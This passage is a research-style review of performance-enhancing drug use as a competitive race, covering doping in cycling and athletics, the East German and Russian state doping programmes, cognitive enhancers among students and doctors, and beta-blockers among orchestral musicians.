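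It is uncertain how much of the improvement is due to the passport, because police raids, surprise tests away from races and the loss of sponsors came within a few years of it. In athletics, the estimated share of endurance athletes at the World Championships who were blood doping fell from 18% in 2011 to 15% in 2013, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Believing that others dope

Insiders disagree about how many of their rivals are doping. When the Commission asked how common doping was in cycling at the time, one respected professional said 90%, another said about 20%, and many said they didn't know. In the study of British club athletes that Petróczi and colleagues cite, the estimate was 3.9% when based on people the athletes knew were doping and 21.4% when based on people they only suspected.

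In 2014 the psychologist Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues combined 63 datasets on the use of banned drugs in sport and exercise. They found that perceived social norms, meaning what people thought others did or approved of, were among the strongest correlates of doping and the intention to dope.

Suspicion of rivals may drive athletes to dope, but there are at least two other explanations for the link between the two. Dopers may come to believe that doping is common, either because they meet suppliers and other users or because the belief eases their conscience. Or something else may cause both the belief and the doping. For example, an athlete who joins a team with a compliant doctor will see more doping and find it easier to dope, whatever he believes about rival teams. Studies that question athletes only once cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to record athletes'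 beliefs before any of them doped and then follow them for years, or give a random half of them accurate figures on how common doping is and see whether fewer of that half went on to dope.

In the cyclists' accounts, the rider first noticed that rivals had become faster and then took the drug. The accounts support the idea that suspicion matters, but they are recollections by riders explaining their own cheating.

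### Would athletes die for a medal?

People often cite Goldman's dilemma as proof that athletes will sacrifice anything to win. In the early 1980s Bob Goldman, an American doctor, asked 198 top athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed victory in every competition for five years and then killed them. He reported that 103, or 52%, said yes.

Later researchers got very different answers. When James Connor and Jason Mazanov put the question to 250 members of the Australian public in 2009, two accepted. Elite athletes might still have differed from the public, so in 2013 Connor, Mazanov and Jules Woolf reported the answers of 212 athletes at an elite track and field meeting in North America. Again only two accepted. The number rose to 13 (6%) if the fatal drug was legal, and to 25 (12%) if the drug was illegal but harmless.

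The results may differ because attitudes changed in the 30 years between the surveys, or because Goldman picked unusual athletes. He published his result in a popular book, and nobody can now check his sample. It's also easy to accept or refuse an imaginary drug. But the newer results are a good reason to stop quoting the 52% as a fact about athletes in general.

They don't show that athletes refuse serious risks. The riders who took EPO faced a small and uncertain chance of death, and could keep their jobs by taking it. Someone who would never trade his life for a medal may still accept that gamble, particularly if he believes everyone around him already has. The dilemma also leaves out rivals, who matter most in an enhancement race. It concerns what athletes would give up to win, but many cyclists doped just to keep up.

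### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, held on 24 May 2026, let athletes take performance-enhancing drugs openly. One competitor swam faster than a world record, but athletes who said they were clean won some events. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the drugs work, though supporters of doping can cite the first and opponents the second.

The swimmer who beat the record wore a type of suit that ordinary competitions prohibit. Such suits can produce records by themselves. Swimmers set 43 world records at the 2009 World Championships in Rome, just before the sport banned the suits. To know what the drugs added, we would need to see the same swimmer race in the same suit without them.

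The clean athletes' wins are also weak evidence that the drugs fail. Each event had so few competitors that the result depended heavily on who entered. An athlete who is naturally 3% faster than a rival will still win if a drug makes the rival 2% faster. The course of drugs was also short, whereas cyclists in the 1990s had whole seasons to adjust their doses and train harder on them, so the results of the Games may understate the effects of prolonged use. The public also has only the winners' word that they were clean.

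The event is slightly more informative about whether people feel forced to copy their rivals. Some athletes said they had declined drugs even though they knew others were using them and faced no penalty for doing the same. Perhaps they expected to win anyway, cared more about their health, or hoped to return to tested competition. A single meeting also puts less pressure on an abstainer than a career does. The young professional cyclist faced doped rivals every week, and his contract depended on the results.

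## State doping programmes in East Germany and Russia

When states compete, a government that wants medals can order its athletes to dope and use its police to hide the order. A professional cyclist who refused EPO could leave the sport, and a few did. A girl at an East German sports boarding school rarely had that option, because her government had already decided that she would take steroids and nobody had told her.

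### The decision in East Berlin

*Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) draws on more than 150 East German documents that officials had failed to destroy, including secret doctoral theses and reports that sports doctors wrote for the Stasi, the secret police. Werner Franke, a cell biologist, and Brigitte Berendonk, a former Olympic discus thrower, campaigned against doping, but courts have since accepted the documents as evidence.

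In the 1960s East Germany had 17 million people and little standing abroad, and its leaders saw sport as a quick and cheap way to improve it. By 1966 male athletes were taking Oral-Turinabol, a muscle-building steroid from the state-owned company Jenapharm, and in 1968 officials began giving it to women too. The ruling party set medal targets in 1969 and moved funding to individual sports, which yield more medals for the money than team sports. According to *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* (Spitzer and Bley, 2026), this ended hundreds of careers in the sports that lost funding.

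On 23 October 1974 a commission of the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party approved a nine-page order that made doping an integral part of training. It put the Sports Medical Service in charge of distributing drugs and recording results, funded research into new substances and ways to avoid detection, and classified the whole programme as a state secret. The research programme became known as State Plan Theme 14.25. The party apparently destroyed its copies of the order, but the Stasi kept one.

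### From the committee to the athlete

In weightlifting, the coaches and the team doctor chose who would get drugs. The doctor wrote a plan and sent it to Manfred Höppner, deputy director of the Sports Medical Service. Instructions then went down through district and club doctors, who gave each coach a week's supply to hand to the athlete. Inspectors randomly checked how many tablets were left.

More than 2,000 athletes preparing for international competitions took the drugs each year. Spitzer and Bley estimate that up to 15,000 athletes, most of them minors, took them over the life of the programme.

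Weightlifters usually knew that they were taking steroids, but children did not. Coaches told the children that the tablets were vitamins, watched them swallow each dose, and forbade them to take any home or tell their parents. Swimmers usually started taking steroids at 14. The official minimum age was 16, but the guidelines also referred to "biological maturity", which officials interpreted so loosely that some children started in primary school.

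Spitzer and Bley consider refusal practically impossible, because officials responded at once with threats, for example to the athlete's education. One teenage sprinter, a world record holder, realised what her tablets were when she saw the changes in her body, and decided to quit. Her school told her it would expel her, but Höppner took pity on her and arranged, as an exception, for her to stop and still graduate. Officials did not allow another girl to stop. She escaped to the West with her "vitamin pills", which a laboratory there identified as Oral-Turinabol. Some women nevertheless refused the testosterone injections that came on top of the tablets. Germans still argue about whether athletes and coaches could have avoided taking part.

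### What the drugs achieved

In 1977 Höppner told the Stasi that, with the help of steroids, women had improved within four years by 4.5 to 5 metres in the shot-put and 4 to 5 seconds in the 400 metres, and men by 2.5 to 4 metres in the shot-put. Some of the improvement must have come from training and, among juniors, from growing up. Höppner also had reason to praise his own programme.

Results from athletes who went on and off the drug are better evidence. In 1968 one shot-putter, who had already trained for almost 14 years, improved her throw by about two metres in 11 weeks on two tablets a day. The next year she could not reach 18 metres without the drug, but set a world record of 20.10 metres with it. Results in women's throwing events also fell worldwide after sports bodies began surprise tests outside competitions in 1989. The winning throw in the women's shot put at the 1996 Olympics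 would have placed sixth in 1980. However, the East German system collapsed at about the same time as the tests began, so they may not fully explain the decline.

Officials wanted to change temperament as well as muscle. From 1979 doctors gave the women's gymnastics team, which included many minors, an experimental steroid called mestanolone that had not been through even the first stage of human trials. They believed it acted more strongly on the mind, producing "positive aggressiveness" and a capacity for harder training without much weight gain. The girls had no say in whether they were made more aggressive. In 1981 scientists also proposed a testosterone nasal spray, partly for events in which they thought aggression would help.

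### Research on not getting caught

A sports research institute in Leipzig led the work. Gymnastics History's *You Don't Treat Children Like That* (2025) reproduces a summary for 1984–88 that also lists two universities, institutes of the Academy of Sciences, an institute of aviation medicine and the pharmaceutical industry.

East German officials put much of their effort into beating the tests. After the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive abroad in 1977, every athlete had to give a urine sample before leaving for a competition with doping controls. A laboratory in Kreischa, which the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had accredited for doping tests, analysed the samples, and officials kept at home anyone who seemed likely to fail.

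The IOC then introduced a test that measured the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related but inactive compound that the body also makes. Jenapharm responded by producing epitestosterone, which had no commercial value, so that top athletes could inject both and keep the ratio normal. Höppner also served on international doping-control committees. In 1984 he told the Stasi that he would break the seals on weightlifters' samples during transport and swap the urine. After Slupianek, none of the athletes on steroids failed an international test.

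### Injuries, trials and compensation

The doctors recorded the harm too. Women's voices deepened permanently, and one double gold medallist could no longer work as an interpreter. Surgeons removed breast tissue from 12 male weightlifters. Steroids can cause foetal malformations, so officials ordered an abortion whenever an athlete taking them became pregnant.

In 1977 a shot-putter fell into a coma from liver damage. His wife, a pharmacist, told a district official, who classified the steroid use as a crime. The authorities confiscated the medical records and kept the athlete in a closed hospital for almost a year, and he did not speak publicly about it until 1994.

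Spitzer and Bley report that 75% of former athletes who underwent medical assessments had osteoarthritis, compared with about 29% of Germans in their fifties. Healthy athletes have less reason to seek an assessment, so the true gap is probably smaller. Extreme training and abuse by coaches also caused some of the damage.

From 1998, German prosecutors charged 67 people, and courts convicted 49, of whom 17 were given suspended prison sentences. Höppner and Manfred Ewald, the head of East German sport, both received probation. The government has paid €10,500 each to 1,643 former athletes, about one in nine if 15,000 is the right total.

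In 2024 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that doped athletes could not claim legal rehabilitation as victims of the regime, because the doping was neither political persecution nor an arbitrary act against an individual. In January 2025 parliament left them out of a new compensation law but passed a resolution calling for their recognition, which the government had not acted on by April 2026. Athletes who apply for monthly benefits must show which drugs they took, when, and in what doses, but the programme's secrecy makes that almost impossible.

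### How Russia hid positive tests

Russia has not had a change of regime that opened its files, so much of the evidence comes from Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory and helped run the scheme. He described it publicly in 2016, after moving to the United States. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. McLaren checked Rodchenkov's account against emails, laboratory data and sample bottles, and published two reports that year.

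McLaren called one technique the "disappearing positive methodology" and said it was used from about 2011 to 2015. When a first screening found a banned drug, the laboratory notified the sports ministry instead of going straight to a full analysis. The deputy minister, Yuri Nagornykh, sent back word to "save" or "quarantine" the athlete. The laboratory reported a saved athlete's sample as negative in WADA's database and processed a quarantined athlete's sample normally.

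This was too risky at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts worked in the laboratory. Selected athletes had therefore supplied clean urine months earlier, and the security service, the FSB, kept it frozen in a building next door. At night, laboratory staff passed the athletes' new samples out of the secure area through a hole in the wall. FSB officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the conspirators swapped the urine and returned the bottles before morning. They added salt or water so that the clean urine matched the density recorded on the athlete's form. McLaren's experts later found scratches inside the caps, impossible salt levels in some samples, and male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players.

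In December 2016 McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the concealment or benefited from it, but this did not prove a doping case against each of them.

### Sanctions, appeals and denials

Russia's track and field and Paralympic teams missed the 2016 Games in Rio. In December 2017 the IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, but let selected Russians compete as neutrals at the 2018 Winter Games. It also disqualified 43 athletes from the 2014 Sochi Games. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decided the appeals of 39 of them in February 2018. It cleared 28 for lack of evidence and upheld the findings against the other 11, but cut their lifetime Olympic bans to a single Games.

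The court's secretary general stressed that the court had not declared the 28 athletes innocent. McLaren had set out to prove that a system existed, but to punish an individual, the IOC had to show what that person had taken or knowingly done, even though the original urine no longer existed.

WADA obtained the Moscow laboratory's data in 2019 and found that someone had deleted and altered parts of it. It imposed four years of sanctions on Russian sport, which CAS halved. Despite the tampering, sports bodies had used the data to sanction about 200 athletes by 2023.

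Some cases took so long that the bans had little effect. In April 2026 a CAS panel found that four Russian rowers had used three steroids in 2014. It gave three of them bans that had expired in July 2023, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*. All four also lost their results from mid-2014 to the end of 2015.

Russia has always denied that the state ran a doping scheme. Alexander Zhukov, then president of the Russian Olympic Committee, repeated the denial in November 2017 (The Moscow Times, 2017). A separate IOC inquiry confirmed the manipulation but found no documents showing that the country's highest authorities knew. Russia came closest to an admission in 2018, when the sports minister accepted the IOC decision based on that inquiry, which had implicated people in the ministry.

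In July 2026 the IOC provisionally lifted a later suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee, which concerned sports bodies in occupied Ukrainian territory rather than doping. The dispute over Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, remains open. In August the sports minister said that a settlement with WADA could lead to reinstatement by autumn (Балакирев 2026, *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью*). But on 6 November WADA confirmed that RUSADA was still non-compliant (Teige 2026, *Who Checks Russia’s Skiers?*). Later that month WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that trust in the agency remained very low (Lenta.ru 2026, *Глава WADA оценил уровень доверия к российской антидопинговой системе*).

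### Who followed whom

Franke and Berendonk argue that by 1974 East Germany faced the same dilemma as individual athletes, because a country had to use steroids to be competitive as long as even a few of its rivals did. The dates are consistent with this for men, since strength athletes in many countries, notably the United States, were already taking steroids when East Germany began in 1966. But East Germany gave steroids to women in 1968, before its rivals did. The practice spread to other communist countries and then, from the mid-1970s, to West Germany and the United States.

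West Germany is a useful comparison because it was the rival East Germany's leaders most wanted to outdo. In 2013 researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin reported that West German scientists had studied steroids and other performance-enhancing drugs with federal money since the 1970s. In 1977 Wolfgang Schäuble, then a young member of parliament, supported very limited use under medical supervision because athletes in some disciplines apparently could no longer keep up without such drugs. His argument suggests that West Germany was following its rivals, but the two countries' research overlapped for years, so it is hard to say who was following whom. By 1979 the Stasi's security plan for East Germany's doping programme included espionage in other countries' sport and research institutions, especially to learn about better drug tests. Both countries could also see the drugs' results in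 events that steroid users were winning.

Prestige explains better than fear of rivals why East Germany was so early to dope women and why it set medal targets by cost. The Iron Curtain Project's *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes* links the 1974 order to improving doping controls abroad, which made uncoordinated drug use risky. The order was not a response to a new discovery about rivals' doping.

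Success also brought athletes and coaches higher pay and foreign travel, so many wanted more steroids than the state allotted them. Some coaches of children aged 9 to 12 tried to get the drugs on the black market.

In Russia, too, prestige is easier to document as a motive than fear of rivals. The country won only three gold medals at the 2010 Winter Olympics and was due to host the next Winter Games. Nagornykh took office after the poor result in 2010. Russian officials complained that Western athletes used banned drugs under medical exemptions, but they pressed this complaint after the scheme was exposed, so it is weak evidence of why the scheme began.

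### When someone else bears the harm

In the earlier example of two equal rivals, the drug was worth taking only if the harm to the user was less than 30, so no informed athlete would choose one whose damage to health was 40. But an official who shares in the glory, and whose own risk of exposure amounts to a loss of only 5, still gains by ordering its use. Drugs that are too harmful for informed athletes to choose can therefore still spread when officials order them.

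Secrecy keeps the risk to officials low. The cyclists' doctors had to hide their work from the police, but in East Germany the police kept the doping secret. Russia has since made it a crime for coaches, doctors and other sports specialists to induce an athlete to dope (Council of Europe, 2021). That puts some of the risk on people who hand out the drugs, though the scheme McLaren described also depended on a ministry and a security service.

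Hundreds of East German doctors and scientists took part, so many people could have refused. Most of the doctors who treated the young swimmers knew about the side effects, and some told the Stasi that the treatment was unethical, but they kept giving the drugs. Involving many people in a chain of command does little to prevent abuse when each of them has a career to lose and can safely tell only the secret police.

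## Stimulants and modafinil among students and professionals

Offices and universities have no equivalent of anti-doping agencies. In *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben*, a review of drug use at work and in daily life, Milin, Ebel and Schäfer (2026) note that taking something to perform better is mostly a private matter there, regulated only by medicines law and safety rules. Detection is therefore weak, and many students and professionals compete for places and promotions, so in theory the conditions favor an enhancement race.

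Students and professionals mainly use amphetamine (Adderall) and methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit disorder, and modafinil, which treats narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. The drugs seem to help healthy people only modestly, but believing that they work is enough for rivals to feel pressure to take them.

### Surgeons

*Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* (Franke, Bagusat et al., 2013) reports a 2011 survey that gave questionnaires to 3,306 German-speaking surgeons at five conferences, of whom 36% responded. Asked directly, 8.9% said they had taken a prescription or illegal drug at least once to sharpen their thinking without a medical need. A randomised-response question, using the same birthday method that researchers used on athletes, gave an estimate of 19.9%. The gap was wider for antidepressants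 taken to improve mood, with 2.4% reporting use when asked directly and an estimated 15.1% under randomised response.

Some of that gap may be response error. If 29% of the surgeons had ignored the instructions, as athletes did on average in the surveys that Sagoe and colleagues combined, and had ticked "yes" or "no" at random, the true rate of cognitive drug use would be about 8%, no higher than the rate they admitted openly. Surgeons who ticked "no" to protect themselves, whatever the question, would make the estimate too low instead.

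Both figures are for lifetime use. Only 3.0% admitted to using a cognitive drug in the past year, and 0.8% in the past week. The surgeons surveyed were 43 on average, but users had first taken a drug at an average age of 24, so much of this use probably dates from their student days or first years working in hospitals.

Surgeons who felt more pressure to perform were more likely to have used drugs. For each additional point on a six-point scale, the odds of having used them were about a third higher for pressure at work and a quarter higher for pressure in private life. Users also tended to earn more. Drug use had no detectable association with working hours, satisfaction with professional success or views of their own career prospects, which counts against the idea that surgeons take drugs to compete for promotion. Current pressure also can't explain past use, since a surgeon who feels pressure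 at 43 may have taken the drug at 24.

### Resident doctors and financiers

For *Cognitive enhancing supplements and medications in United States Resident Physicians* (2022), Etheridge, Kennedy and colleagues invited all 638 residents (qualified doctors training in a speciality) at the University of Utah to take an anonymous survey, and 296 (46%) did. The researchers estimated from the answers that 19.2% had used amphetamine, 11.1% modafinil and 6.3% methylphenidate.

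Some of this use was medical treatment rather than enhancement. About 7% of the respondents had a diagnosis of attention deficit disorder, and about 8% had shift work sleep disorder, which doctors treat with modafinil. If all of them took the matching drug, about 12% of respondents used amphetamine and 3% used modafinil without the matching diagnosis. More than 80% skipped the question about how often they took the drugs, so the results don't distinguish a resident who once borrowed a pill before an exam from one who takes it every morning.

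The highest figure for doctors comes from Israel, where 51.5% of 342 medical residents surveyed had used methylphenidate (Climan, 2023, *Is residents' use of cognitive enhancers a cause for concern?*). About a third of these users, or 18% of all respondents, had no relevant diagnosis.

There is much less evidence on finance. Researchers at the University of Melbourne sent an anonymous online survey to people in the Australian financial services industry and asked how common they thought drug use was, because people are reluctant to report their own. The project summary, *Use of pharmaceutical cognitive enhancers in the Australian financial services industry*, gives no sample size, response rate or percentages. Reported use differed between sectors. The researchers had expected each sector to favour different drugs to suit its work, but the differences they found could have been due to chance.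 Answers about colleagues also include mere suspicion, as they did among British club athletes.

### Larger and newer surveys

The first four rows of the table come from the German surveys that Milin and colleagues review. The others come from *Neuroenhancement and mental health in students from four faculties*, *Student Cognitive Enhancement with Non-Prescribed Modafinil. Is it Cheating?* (Kesta and Newton, 2024), and *Use and Propensity to Use Substances as Cognitive Enhancers*. The figures for the four occupations and for Mainz include cannabis and illegal stimulants.

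| Group | Replies | Response rate | Used in past year | Ever used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German adults, prescription drugs | 22,101 | 57% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| German employees, prescription drugs | 11,197 | 57% | 2.6% | – |
| Four German occupations | 4,166 | – | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| Students at Mainz | 3,984 | 14% | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| Students in four faculties | 1,010 | 18% | – | 12.4% (while studying) |
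| British students, modafinil without a prescription | 200 | Paid panel | – | 11.5% |
| Italian medical students, amphetamine | 363 | 84% | – | 0.8% |

Students seem to use these drugs more than workers do, but the student surveys that found high use got few replies or recruited volunteers. People who have taken a drug may be more interested in answering a survey about it. The Italian survey, which nearly everyone answered, found almost no use, and none of its students had taken modafinil or methylphenidate in the past month. Use may be lower in Italy, but this result is still a good reason to distrust the higher figures. The often-repeated claim that one academic in five takes such drugs has the same problem. It comes from a 2008 online poll of 1,400 readers of the journal *Nature*, and *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* notes that critics soon complained of participation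 bias.

New surveys are not always comparable with old ones. The large survey of German adults appeared in 2025 but used answers from 2019 and 2020. Another 2025 paper, *Investigating cognitive-enhancing supplement use among students at a Dutch life science university*, reported use by 11.5% of 287 students, but that figure is for supplements. In July 2026, *Predictors of Psychoactive and Nootropic Substance Use Among Romanian University Healthcare Students* counted 362 of 402 respondents as users, which is plausible only under a very broad definition of use. For comparison, 62% of adults in the German survey had used coffee or other caffeinated drinks to think better.

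Use has not climbed much over the years, although it should have if rivals were copying one another. When Singh, Bard and Jackson (2014), in *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest*, surveyed 877 students in the UK and Ireland in 2012, fewer than 10% had ever used modafinil, methylphenidate or Adderall for cognitive enhancement, not far below Kesta and Newton's 11.5% for modafinil in 2023. At Mainz, past-year use was 10.4% in 2019, 11.3% in 2020 and 8.0% in 2021, though the pandemic complicates the comparison. Surveys for DAK, a German health insurer, show use among employees rising from 5.0% to 6.7% over six years, including drugs taken for mood. Slow growth does not prove that rivalry is absent, because competitive use can level off with only a few people taking part, but nothing in these figures resembles the spread of EPO through professional cycling.

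### Varying what colleagues do

A survey can't easily show that someone took a pill because a colleague did, so researchers have written vignettes, or short stories, that differ in how they describe the colleagues, and asked readers to respond.

Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use*, analysed the answers of 2,877 students at four German universities. Each student read about a woman who was considering taking a drug to help her memorise material for an exam. The researchers randomly varied the drug's price, benefits and side effects, and whether none, half or all of her friends and acquaintances used such drugs. The students then rated, from 0 to 9, how willing they would be to take the drug in her position.

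Willingness was 29% higher when half of her friends used the drugs than when none did, and 32% higher when all of them did. A drug that tripled the amount she could memorise raised willingness by about as much, compared with one that added 5%. But 65% of the students flatly refused, and the average rating was only about 1, so a 30% increase is about a third of a point on the scale.

Friends are not necessarily rivals, either. If all of a student's friends take a drug, she may conclude that it is safe, or that nobody will think less of her for taking it. The experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because strong criticism from people around them reduced participants' willingness by 29%. Sattler and colleagues also mention an earlier survey in which only 7.5% of respondents said they would take stimulants if their friends did.

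Dinh, Humphries and Chatterjee (2020), in *Public Opinion on Cognitive Enhancement Varies across Different Situations*, varied colleagues' drug use and competition separately. The 2,519 participants were American adults who were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and who passed an attention check. They read about a student or employee called M. Miller and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was for Miller to take pills such as Adderall. In one question, very few, half or most of Miller's classmates or coworkers took such pills. In another, which varied competition, very few, half or most of them were sure of a job or promotion.

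Participants found the pills more acceptable when more of Miller's peers took them. Fiercer competition made the pills slightly less acceptable. The same was true when a smaller group of 1,083 participants judged using the pills in their own jobs or courses. Dinh and colleagues suggest that people see a scarce promotion as a contest that someone must lose, and so think more about fairness.

This is evidence against the idea that competition makes people approve of drugs, but competition could still make people take them. Someone can believe that taking a pill is unfair when promotions are scarce and still take one for fear of losing, as many cyclists did with EPO. Each participant also answered all three versions of each question and could see what was changing, which may have exaggerated the differences.

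Encouragement from superiors had the largest effect of all. The more of Miller's teachers or supervisors encouraged taking the pills, the more acceptable participants found them. Armed forces have long gone further than encouragement. Dinh and colleagues mention that in 1942 the Royal Air Force recommended 10 mg of Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine, for each mission.

### Who feels pressed?

Students and doctors tend to deny that other people's drug use puts pressure on them to take drugs. Most of the Utah residents felt pressure to perform well and feared falling behind, but most disagreed that they felt pressure to take a drug because colleagues did. The odds of using medication were only about 5% higher among residents who did feel that pressure. In a 2024 British survey of medical students, many said they would not feel pressured to take modafinil if their peers were using it, while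 others said it might influence them. However, only 33 of about 2,000 students replied.

Kesta and Newton got a different response when they asked 200 British students about other people. The students tended to agree that if modafinil became common, people who didn't want it might feel forced to take it. But when they ranked four considerations relevant to whether taking modafinil was cheating, they put coercion last.

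The two British results are compatible. Students may think they can resist but others can't, and few people like to describe themselves as followers. The questions also concern different situations. With about one student in ten using modafinil, an abstainer has little to keep up with, but that could change if half the class took it. A 22-year-old interviewed for the English study *It Was Me on a Good Day* said that if people around him started taking the drugs, he might feel he should too. He also mentioned deadlines and falling behind with work, which could tempt him even if he had no rivals.

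### Tiredness, boredom, attention and supply

Apart from rivalry, fatigue is the most obvious explanation for this drug use. About three-quarters of the Utah residents who took medication said they wanted more time to study or work, and a similar share wanted better concentration, memory or alertness. Milin and colleagues find that perceived stress consistently predicts use, and that employees are at greater risk if they overcommit themselves or feel poorly rewarded for their effort. Long hours alone don't explain the pattern, since they made no detectable difference among the German surgeons. Of the Israeli residents who used methylphenidate, 87.5% took it to study for their final exam and 18.7% took it to stay alert on night shifts.

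Fatigue and rivalry are also hard to separate as motives. If one associate in a law firm takes modafinil and bills 70 hours a week, the partners may come to expect 70 hours from the others. Another associate who then takes the drug would truthfully give tiredness as the reason.

Researchers have studied boredom less. In the German vignette experiment, students who often put off their work were more willing to take the drug, and those who enjoyed their subject were less willing. Exam anxiety mattered more, with willingness rising 38% for each point on a four-point anxiety scale. Students who considered themselves less able were no more willing than the rest, which is a little surprising if people take these drugs to catch up with stronger rivals.

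Some users may be treating a disorder that no doctor has diagnosed. *The off-prescription use of modafinil* (Teodorini, Rycroft and Smith-Spark, 2020) surveyed 219 people who took modafinil without a prescription. Of these, 22% had a psychiatric diagnosis, mostly of depression or anxiety, and those with a diagnosis reported greater benefits from the drug. The survey recruited through online drug and student forums, so its respondents were hardly typical. Kesta and Newton cite newer research in which people who took modafinil to think better scored higher on inattention and procrastination, which suggests that some have an undiagnosed attention disorder. For those people, the drug is closer to treatment than to self-enhancement.

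Supply also affects use. In Britain it is legal to possess modafinil without a prescription, though not to sell it, and a dose costs about £1 online. Possessing methylphenidate or dexamphetamine without a prescription is a crime. A review that Kesta and Newton cite found that 9.9% of British students had used modafinil, 3.3% methylphenidate and 1.9% dexamphetamine. Prescribing a drug can also make it easier for other people to get. Nicholson, Mayho and Sharp (2015), in *Cognitive enhancing drugs and the workplace*, a British Medical Association report, noted that American students could readily get methylphenidate from classmates who took it for attention deficit disorder. Easier access lets people act on whatever motive they have, so it is compatible with rivalry as an explanation.

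There is reasonable evidence that people are more willing to take these drugs when others around them do, but much weaker evidence that they take them to outcompete those people.

### Staff and founders of AI companies

None of these surveys sampled the staff or founders of AI companies. Stories about a founder taking pills are anecdotes, and even a true one doesn't show how many other founders take them or why that founder started. The surveys of doctors and employees are a poor substitute, because a hospital resident mostly has to pass an exam and get through night shifts. A founder may be competing with a few known rivals for a market, which is closer to the cyclists' position.

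## Beta-blockers against stage fright in musicians

Classical musicians have taken beta-blockers for stage fright since the 1970s, especially before auditions. This is the clearest established case of professionals suppressing an emotion to compete. Stimulant use among office workers and students is less common than beta-blocker use among musicians, and is mostly for staying awake or concentrating.

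Auditions give musicians good reason to be nervous. For *Musical Performance and Biomedical Human Enhancement*, Saltzstein (2026) interviewed 15 American woodwind players. They said that an orchestra or military band may invite 150 to 200 people to audition for a single flute or clarinet post. The first round can cut the group to ten, and a few wrong notes are likely to end a player's chances. The winner may get a well-paid job for life.

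### How the drugs quiet the body

A frightened person's body releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, which attach to beta receptors on cells in the heart and muscles. The heart races and the hands shake, which makes it hard to draw a bow slowly across a string. Propranolol, the beta-blocker that musicians use most, occupies these receptors without activating them, so adrenaline has less effect. *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs*, a review of treatments for anxiety, suggests taking 40 mg one hour before a performance.

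The drug may also reduce fear indirectly. Bourgeois's *The Management of Performance Anxiety with Beta-Adrenergic Blocking Agents* describes a loop in which performers notice their racing heart and trembling hands, worry that the audience will notice too, and become more frightened, which makes the symptoms worse. A beta-blocker weakens this loop by removing the symptoms.

The best evidence for this comes from *Stage fright in musicians* (1982), a trial in which 22 string players took either a placebo or atenolol, a beta-blocker that hardly enters the brain. Atenolol did not change how frightened the players were before the concert, but those who took it reported less fear during it. Their adrenaline and noradrenaline, measured in urine, rose twice as much as in the placebo group, so the drug had blocked the body's response to these hormones without preventing their release. However, the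 players rated their fear during the concert only after it was over, and those who had played well may have remembered being calmer than they were.

### Do musicians play better on them?

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers ran several double-blind trials, in which neither the performers nor the judges knew who had taken the drug and who had taken a placebo. The table shows the trials that assessed performance quality.

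| Year | Drug and dose | Performers | Performance compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Oxprenolol, 40 mg | 24 string players | Better |
| 1982 | Propranolol, 40 mg | 29 musicians, in two trials | Better |
| 1982 | Atenolol, 100 mg | 22 string players | Steadier technique before an audience |
| 1983 | Pindolol, 5 mg | Instrumentalists | Better among the stronger players |
| 1984 | Nadolol, 40 mg | String players | Better bowing and intonation |
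| 1985 | Nadolol, 20, 40 or 80 mg | Singers | Slightly better at 20 mg, worse at 40 and 80 mg |

The atenolol trial measured how evenly the players performed fast notes, trills and vibrato. With an audience, their playing was about 26% more uneven than without one when they took placebo, but about 7% less uneven when they took atenolol, a difference that could be due to chance. The drug seems to have prevented the audience from worsening the players' technique, without making it better than when they played alone.

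In *Effect of Oxprenolol on Stage-Fright in Musicians*, James, Griffith and colleagues (1977) found the greatest improvement in the players most affected by nerves, and at the first of the two performances. Calm people may do worse on a beta-blocker. Bourgeois describes a trial in which oxprenolol improved the scores of bowlers whose hearts raced during competition but lowered the scores of the others.

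Beta-blockers don't work by sedating people. In the 1984 trial, musicians played slightly worse on a small dose of the sedative diazepam (Valium). In the propranolol study, musicians' stage fright got worse when they took terbutaline, which stimulates the receptors that beta-blockers block.

Chmiela, Lachowska and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beta-blockers in Musicians* that the drugs can relieve physical symptoms for a short time, but that the trials were small and old and measured performance in different ways. They also cite reviews from 2016 and 2025 that found no good evidence that beta-blockers treat anxiety disorders. This doesn't contradict the trials, because someone who is anxious all day has problems beyond physical symptoms such as shaking hands.

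The drugs can also impair a performance. One violinist had trouble with vibrato, a deliberate tremor, when taking a beta-blocker every day for high blood pressure, but not when taking it occasionally for stage fright. Beta-blockers can narrow the airways or slow the heart too much, so they are risky for some people who borrow a tablet from a colleague.

### How many players take them

The best-known survey comes from the International Conference of Symphony and Opera Musicians (ICSOM), which represents players in the main American orchestras. ICSOM sent its questionnaire in May 1986 and published the results in August 1987. It repeated the survey in 2015 (*The 2015 Musicians' Health Survey Results*, 2017).

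| | 1987 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who replied | 2,212 | 447 |
| Had used a beta-blocker | 27% | 70% |
| Of those, would use one for an audition | 72% | 90% |
| Of those, would use one for a solo | – | 74% |
| Of those, would use one for an orchestral concert | 4% | 36% |

In 1987, 70% of the users took beta-blockers occasionally without a prescription, and 11% did so with one. The remaining 19% took them daily on prescription, for heart conditions, according to *The Ethics and Legality of Beta Blockers for Performance Anxiety*, an article for music teachers. So only about 22% of all the players were using beta-blockers for their nerves. Saltzstein reports that most musicians now get the drug from a general practitioner, though some share it with friends.

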